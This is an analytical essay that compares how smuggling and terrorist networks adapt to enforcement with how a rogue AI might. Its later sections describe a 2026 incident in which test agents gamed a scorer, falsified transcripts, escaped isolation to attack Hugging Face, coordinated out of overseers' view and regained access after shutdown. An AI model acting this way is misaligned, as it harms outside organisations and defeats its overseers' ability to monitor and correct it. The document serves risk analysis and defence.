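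The local traffickers estimate the risk of each route from experience. In the simplest setting, after *s* seizures in *t* months, they put the monthly chance of a seizure at (*s* + 2)/(*t* + 2.5). Their estimate for a route they have never used is therefore 80 percent. After ten months, it falls to 16 percent if there were no seizures and to 40 percent if there were three.

A single agent represents all the forces trying to stop traffickers. It can watch only a limited number of routes each month, so it chooses the ones where it expects the most success. A large seizure makes it more likely to return to the same route, until the seizures there get smaller. The agent's capacity grows when it seizes more cocaine than its target and shrinks when it seizes less, because the researchers assumed that budgets follow results.

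Magliocca and colleagues compared the simulation with a US government database of known cocaine shipments. The simulation reproduced the spread of trafficking southward from Guatemala and Honduras. The simulated traffickers first used the direct routes to the north because these were the most profitable. After seizures, they switched to shorter journeys through countries further south, such as Panama. In each new area, shipments first concentrated in a few places, then scattered among many as seizures began there.

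When the researchers gave the enforcement side more capacity, it seized a greater volume of cocaine. But with capacity above the baseline, the total value of its seizures did not rise significantly, and the number of active trafficking locations did not fall. Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction has made trafficking as widespread as it is, and that more interdiction would spread it further.

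This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the simulation. The researchers set the amount of cocaine entering Central America from outside estimates, so seizures could not discourage production. They also used part of the database to tune the simulation, so a match in those places is weaker evidence. The simulation did match the record in a few places left out of the tuning, including Nicaragua's southern Atlantic region. The researchers left the question of what would happen if interdiction ended for later work.

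The simulation performed much worse without the two large organizations. Local traffickers kept to routes that looked good locally, and in nearly every area the simulation predicted too little cocaine or predicted it too late. The simulated trade moved to remote places only when someone compared risks across the whole region. This supports the view that adaptation needs some central coordination, at least for finding new routes.

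In the NarcoLogic model, the enforcement agent can seize a shipment but cannot arrest the people who sent it, so a trafficking organization can make mistakes indefinitely and keep learning. A mistake can end a real group, so any estimate of how much learning speed helps one has to include that risk.

### Closing time and recovery time

A simple model can use three quantities. The closing time, *C*, is how long an agency needs to detect a method and shut it off. The recovery time, *R*, is how long the network then needs to find another working method. Each closure also has a chance, *p*, of ending the group for good, for example through arrests.

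If *p* is zero, the group alternates between *C* months of work and *R* months of searching, so its methods work for a share *C*/(*C* + *R*) of the time. If *p* is greater than zero, the group is certain of one working period, has a chance 1 − *p* of a second, (1 − *p*)² of a third, and so on. Its expected working time before removal is

*C*[1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + …] = *C*/*p*.

The recovery time does not appear in this result. The table uses invented numbers, starting with *C* = 10 months, *R* = 2 months and *p* = 0.25.

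| Case | Share of time working, ignoring *p* | Expected working months before removal | Expected months from start to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 83% | 40 | 46 |
| Network halves its recovery time | 91% | 40 | 43 |
| Agency halves its closing time | 71% | 20 | 26 |
| Network halves its chance of removal | 83% | 80 | 94 |

A network that recovers twice as fast looks more successful at any given moment, but it still works for the same 40 months in total before the police remove it. The police remove it earlier because returning to work sooner also brings the next closure sooner. An agency that closes methods twice as fast halves the network's total working time, even if the network always finds a new method within weeks.

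Faster recovery helps most when closures are frequent. If the agency needs one month to close a method, halving a two-month recovery raises the share of time the network has a working method from 33 to 50 percent. If the agency needs ten months, the same improvement adds only eight percentage points. The booters that returned a median of 19 hours after a seizure would have gained almost nothing by returning in ten hours, since the next wave of seizures was months away.

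However, Manzi and Calderoni's simulation suggests that a network with debts and employees may not survive the long gap in income that a very slow recovery causes, so a longer *R* would also raise *p*. Faster recovery then lengthens the group's working life, at least until the gaps are short enough for the group to survive.

The model describes one group, but a trade can continue after that group has gone. If another group takes over three months after each removal, the average gap between working methods with the starting values is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25 months, and someone is supplying customers 82 percent of the time. If every closure ended a group, that figure would fall only to 77 percent. Arresting traffickers may do little to reduce the trade when replacements arrive that quickly, while closing methods sooner reduces it no matter who runs it.

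These quantities are hard to measure for real groups. The closing time begins when a group first uses a method, but the police may only know when they first noticed it, which makes them look faster than they were. Their data also omit the methods they never found. A group that returns under another name may appear to have gone for good, so the analyst overestimates *p* and can't record a recovery time for one of the more capable groups.

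### When learning changes more than the recovery time

The expected working time of 40 months is based on each new method lasting as long as the one before. A network that understands why its last method failed may choose a better one, which lengthens *C*. If each new method lasts 20 percent longer than the last, the expected working time rises to 10/(1 − 0.75 × 1.2), or 100 months. If the agency learns better and each method lasts 20 percent less time than the last, it falls to 25 months. If the effects of the two sides' learning cancel out, it stays at 40 months, and an outsider might see constant changes of method without either side gaining.

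This kind of learning may require a network to recover more slowly. A group that resumes work after one month instead of two may not have found out what went wrong. If the method it hurriedly chooses lasts eight months instead of ten, the group has a working method 89 percent of the time instead of 83, but its expected working time falls from 40 months to 32. The traffickers in Montreal who became reckless after losing shipments may have made this mistake.

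Learning can also lower *p*. A group that keeps its organizers away from shipments may lose just as many loads but survive more of the investigations that follow. In the model, halving *p* doubles the expected working time, while faster recovery doesn't change it. Networks that recover quickly don't always have a low *p*. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* summarizes earlier comparisons, which found that networks built on personal contact, like those of the Mafia, were more fragile under targeted attack but often recovered faster. If *p* were 0.5 and *R* one month, such a network's methods would work 91 percent of the time, but it could expect only 20 months of work.

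A group may also learn to do more in each working month. If it does damage *d* a month, its expected total is *dC*/*p*, so doubling *d* has the same effect as doubling the closing time. In practice these quantities are linked, because a smuggler who doubles his shipments gives the police twice as many chances to find one, and the shorter closing time may cancel the gain. Clauset and Gleditsch's results suggest that terrorist groups mostly raised *d* by attacking more often, which required more people.

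The total matters less if a single success is irreversible. Suppose each working month brings a 1 percent chance of such a success. With the starting values, the group has about a 30 percent chance of succeeding before the agency removes it. Halving the closing time reduces this to 17 percent, while halving the recovery time leaves it unchanged. If the monthly chance is 5 percent, the group's chance of succeeding with the starting values rises to 73 percent.

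Recovery time does matter if the opportunity has a deadline, such as an election or the arrival of new equipment that will block every method the group knows. A group that recovers quickly can make more attempts before the deadline, although each failure still carries the risk of removal.

In some plots, the group never needs to recover. The London bombers of July 2005 needed their plan to work only once. For such a group, the speed that matters is how quickly it can prepare. If preparation takes *A* months, and the police are equally likely to discover the plot in any month and need *C* months on average, the chance of finishing undetected is e^(−*A*/*C*). When *A* and *C* are both ten months, the chance is 37 percent. It rises to 61 percent if the group learns to prepare in five months, and falls to 14 percent if the police instead learn to detect such plots in five months on average.

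## Whether faster learning would be decisive for a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not authorize and acts outside their control. It might try to keep running and gather resources for years, in which case it would need to succeed repeatedly, as a smuggler does. Or it might prepare a single act that nobody could undo, and need to succeed only once, like the London bombers of July 2005.

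In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage decisive if it would let its holder dominate the world completely. Drug traffickers have never had such an advantage. The Colombian trade survived decades of enforcement without taking over the Colombian state, which it didn't need to do because its customers kept paying. A rogue AI that learned as well as the best traffickers might become a lasting and expensive problem without defeating any government. Faster learning would be decisive only if it led to something that governments could no longer reverse.

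### Two views of what speed would bring

Bostrom argues that software would have several advantages over human minds. A program can make exact copies of itself, the copies can have the same goals, and one copy can transfer its knowledge to the others as data instead of teaching them. A network of such copies would not need to recruit friends and relatives to ensure loyalty. If the police shut down its best hacker, the network would keep that hacker's skills as long as another copy was running.

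Human approval also takes time. Joshua Keating writes in Vox that current AI models already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself across the servers it had access to before people switched it off. OpenAI warns in an August 2026 technical report that organizations should no longer assume that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction, or that human attention limits how many things an attacker can try at once.

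In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world and seeing what happens, which limits how fast any AI can learn. They also expect defenders to use AI to find their own weaknesses. A rogue AI would still need advanced chips, electricity and money, and its attempts to get them could leave payment records or unusual network traffic. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses an even more optimistic RAND paper, which argues that people can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure even from a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

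Both sides could agree that copies share information quickly and still disagree about how much that matters. A network of copies would have a great advantage if poor communication is the main thing holding illicit networks back, but faster communication would help much less if the hard part is finding out what works or getting enough computers. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on this, because investigators could read what hundreds of AI agents wrote to one another.

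### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI later gave three researchers access to the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents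 involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to pass without really solving their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

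The agents organized themselves quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on any of the tasks, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). Early on 11 July, one agent got Hugging Face's systems to disclose internal data, and by the afternoon most of the agents on the board had dropped other work to join in. The Medellín traffickers may have needed years to develop a new delivery method after losing a shipment.

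Yet the agents spent most of those days trying to evade a check that OpenAI had not implemented. Their way of cheating would have worked on the first night, but they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Hundreds of agents looked for ways around the supposed check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. About ten hours after the main board began, the agent that had started it gave its notes, including the false assumption, to a newer agent with more computing time left.

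Each agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so none could report its score to the others. Some agents left behind programs that were supposed to send the others information about the scorer, but the agents kept the assumption. They shared what they knew far faster than any smuggling network, but could not easily get the one piece of feedback that would have corrected them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, at least for a problem where the answer depends on a test the learner cannot observe.

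### How quickly the companies responded

OpenAI's report makes it possible to estimate closing and recovery times. All the dates are from 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test can continue |
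| 4–6 July | The agents' activity overloads the service, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the messages |
| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and disables the message board |

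OpenAI took about 54 days to close the first message board and less than 12 to close the second. This difference may not show rapid learning, because the first closure was partly an accident. OpenAI replaced the service because it had failed and agents had gained control of it, but the incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were using it to cooperate.

Recovery was much faster. The first of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started running at about 9 p.m. on 7 July, and about 19 hours later agents were exchanging messages using a different technique. Hugging Face took about two days to shut the agents out after the first disclosure of its data.

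OpenAI's delay differed from the Pentagon's because stopping a test required no new budget or supplier. People inside the company noticed the board in May and again in June, but no one stopped the agents in response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

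OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have called in its security team more than a day before the breach, but this is its own judgement about an incident it had already studied. The monitoring also relies partly on reading the models' written reasoning, which pursuers could not do for an AI running on servers they did not control.

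### Sharing and trusting information

The advantage in sharing information also applies to AI agents and appears to be much greater for them, but it has limits. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, because the main board's message list had become too long to use easily. Nobody wrote to it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and the first clear case investigators found of an agent copying the idea came about eight hours after that. Thirteen hours is fast for an organization, but much slower than every copy learning a lesson at once.

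The agents also had trouble knowing whom to trust, although most of them were copies of the same model. On 13 July, one accidentally posted under another's name and caused an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures to prove who they were, much as sellers on drug markets do. At least once, an agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents also had some hierarchy. One agent sent nearly 20 percent of all work assignments on 9 July, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that began with its orders. Other agents took over much of the coordination during the attack. This fits the evidence from Medellín, al-Qaeda and the simulated cocaine trade that some central direction helps a network apply what it learns.

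Conflicts of interest among the agents seem to have been weaker than in terrorist groups. Some agents ran experiments for the others despite a high risk of failing their own tasks as a result, which let the group try things that no self-interested member would have tried. But the agent that had proposed one kind of risky experiment deleted its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because the experiment might have made it fail.

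### Secrecy

The trade-off between efficiency and security also applies to a rogue AI. The agents' heavy use of the shared service caused the failure of 4 July, which led OpenAI to investigate. A rogue AI outside its developer's systems could encrypt its messages, but thousands of busy copies would still produce traffic and use a lot of computing power. If it reduced this activity to avoid attention, it would learn more slowly.

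The agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and the written reasoning they saw was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an AI that could falsify records well would reduce the advantage that enforcement agencies usually have after a seizure.

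Capturing a copy could also teach defenders more than arresting a smuggler does. A prisoner can refuse to talk, and the police can't rerun his last job under different conditions, but researchers who hold a model can run it thousands of times to see how other copies are likely to behave. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. It found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the rate of these attacks more than a hundredfold. Compartmentation therefore protects a network of near-identical copies less than it protects a network of people, since defenders can learn a good deal about the other copies by studying one.

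Copies of a model don't always make the same choice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a version of the investigators' report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board joined the attack, so defenders could hardly have relied on refusals to stop it.

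### Memory after a shutdown

Losing members has largely the opposite effect here, because the agents' notes outlasted the agents. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain high-level access, without needing contact with those earlier agents.

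A model can also retain experience through training. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed, and it reports that training rewarded some agents for improvised communication. Erasing the messages on 6 July would not have removed what the model had learned, which may explain why the agents were communicating again within a day. The agents may instead have found the problem easy enough to solve again from scratch, since two of them started separate boards about five hours apart on 8 July, and the second agent did not know about the first board.

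The loss of coordinators still seems to have mattered. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped considerably, although the remaining agents later copied some of the company's source code. The drop does not show how much the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary agents stopped too and the attack had produced little information about the scorer.

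Copies also have a weakness that a human network lacks, because they all depend on a few files containing the trained model. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of research models and locked those files away. Even so, it found another version still running on 29 July, inside its own systems. Finding every copy of a model that had spread to other people's computers would be far harder.

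### Practical skill

Software changes how a network can gain and keep mētis, at least for work on computers. Thousands of agents can practise at once, and training can then build what worked into a model that anyone can copy. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. But OpenAI supplied the computers, tasks and rewards, which a rogue AI would have to obtain itself before it could learn the same way.

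A rogue AI might also hesitate to train a better version of itself. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical model that escapes because it considers designing a successor too risky, since the successor might not share its goals. Such an AI could keep changing its tactics but could not safely become much more capable. That would make Bostrom's decisive advantage hard to reach, because tactics alone rarely give one side a lead the other can't recover from.

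There is less reason to expect rapid learning outside computing. In a May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal of the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin accept that generative AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, more accessible and larger in scale. But they find "limited evidence" that it fundamentally changes terrorism or makes terrorists much better at carrying out operations.

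The article's conclusion agrees with Kenney's finding that instructions are a poor substitute for practice. But it concerns people who use AI as a tool, and who still have to do the physical work and avoid the police. An AI that acted for itself on computers would not face the same obstacles, so the article is much better evidence about bombs than about cyberattacks. It was also published two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

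### Selection

It is unclear whether selection would help a rogue AI. Arrests improve a population of traffickers only if some are better than others, and copies of one model differ less than people do. The agents' shared mistake about the scorer shows the danger of this similarity. A defence that stops one copy may also stop the rest, just as inspectors who learned to find one smuggler's false wall could catch every smuggler who used the same design.

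Defenders may unintentionally select among AI systems. If a developer withdraws every model it catches breaking the rules, the remaining models may break them less often or be harder to catch. Detected incidents would fall in either case, so the developer could not tell from the count alone which had happened. Police face the same difficulty when seizures decline at a port.

The agents' speed may also not be typical of the same models doing ordinary work. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI ran. Agents with unsolved tasks were heavily overrepresented, and participation rose with the amount of computing that OpenAI allowed an agent.

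### Closing and recovery times for copies

If each closure carries the same risk of ending a group for good, recovering faster does not increase the total time the group operates. The same is true of a rogue AI, but its risk from each closure could be very different. In July, OpenAI could end the agents' activity once it understood what was happening, because almost everything they needed was in its data centres. If copies were also running on servers in twenty countries, blocking one method or closing one data centre would remove very little. The number of places where an AI can run may therefore matter more to its survival than whether it finds a new method in an hour or a week.

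A very short closing time doesn't guarantee safety either. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a test in which an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for only about an hour but ran on 15 real systems in that time. Human investigators can hardly work faster than that, so defenders would have to prevent such actions or let software stop them automatically.

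### AI on the defending side

Defenders used AI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, and estimate that the computing would have cost about $400,000. They say the work would have been impossible in that time without AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

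The AI quickly produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but some of it was wrong, and one early error left a large amount of data out of a chart. The AI also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them, though they found no case of this. A police force that used a gang's members as its analysts would have a similar problem. AI can help defenders keep up only if they can trust it or check its work, and checking takes human time.

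### Responding to an AI that has spread

Governments have to find out who is behind an attack before they can respond to it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises on advanced AI, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn until the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker was one of their main needs, because the international response depended on it. The designers chose the delay of a week, so it does not predict how long a real government would take.

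OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the conditions for doing so were unusually good. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, and the two companies could compare stolen passwords and other evidence. An AI running outside its developer's systems might leave no such records with any company, and a government might first suspect a foreign state.

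Once a government knew it was facing a rogue AI, its fastest options might be very destructive. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three for RAND: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI systems to fight the rogue one. He chose them because a country could in principle use them quickly and without waiting for others. He told Vox that people tend to put forward such "wild options" as if they were viable.

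The first two would also disrupt hospitals, banks and the defenders' own communications, so leaders would want to be very sure before using them, which would add to the delay. Safeguards built in advance avoid this problem because nobody has to make a catastrophic decision in a hurry. They include securing the files that contain powerful models and tracking the chips needed to run them.

### What a test can show about a long contest

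Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to zero. According to the article, his estimate is a personal judgement, and the incident can't be used to estimate the rate of future catastrophes. Delangue's company is in the business of sharing AI models, so he has an interest in people regarding them as safe.

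The incident is weak evidence about a sustained contest because the agents and Hugging Face hardly competed. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it was paying for the computers the agents used. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no apparent plan to survive outside it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). When Hugging Face shut them out, some of the remaining agents did not identify the cause. One attributed the failure to an overloaded service and waited. Nobody observed the same agents trying to get past Hugging Face's new defences.

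The agents also lacked a smuggler's reason to be careful, because they had little to lose. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and two co-authors found that an agent unable to solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or OpenAI's scoring caught it cheating. A rogue AI that expected people to delete it after a mistake might take fewer risks and therefore learn more slowly.

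These differences could also mean that the incident understates the danger. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI still took almost two weeks to stop them. A system trying to avoid detection might have lasted longer. The independent investigators could not examine the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems because OpenAI asked them to look only at the period up to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

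Later reports suggest the problem continued. Financiarul's summary of an October 2026 Fortune article counts more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading developers left their test environments and attacked outside organizations, including US government websites. By then OpenAI had cancelled the release of one model and suspended the training of its most advanced systems. The total shows that such incidents are common, but not whether any agent learned from an earlier incident or how long each one lasted, so it is weak evidence of which side is learning faster.

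### Why outlasting the police is different from winning

The drug trade survives partly because customers' money attracts replacements for the traffickers police remove. If defenders removed every copy of a rogue AI, nobody would be paying for a replacement in the same way. Developers would keep training new models because customers want useful ones, and some of these might also escape control, but they would not necessarily have the same aims. Complete removal could therefore be a lasting success, which it rarely is in drug enforcement.

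Losing to a rogue AI would also have different consequences from losing to smugglers. A government can lose to smugglers for fifty years and remain in power, because smugglers need the customers, banks and roads that a functioning society provides. A rogue AI would also need electricity and chip factories. As long as people ran them, the AI would have a reason not to destroy that society, and people would have a way to stop it. Faster learning would become decisive if it let the AI do without people's help, or control them, before they recognized what was happening. None of the agents in July came close to that, and the history of smuggling and terrorism includes no illicit network that did.
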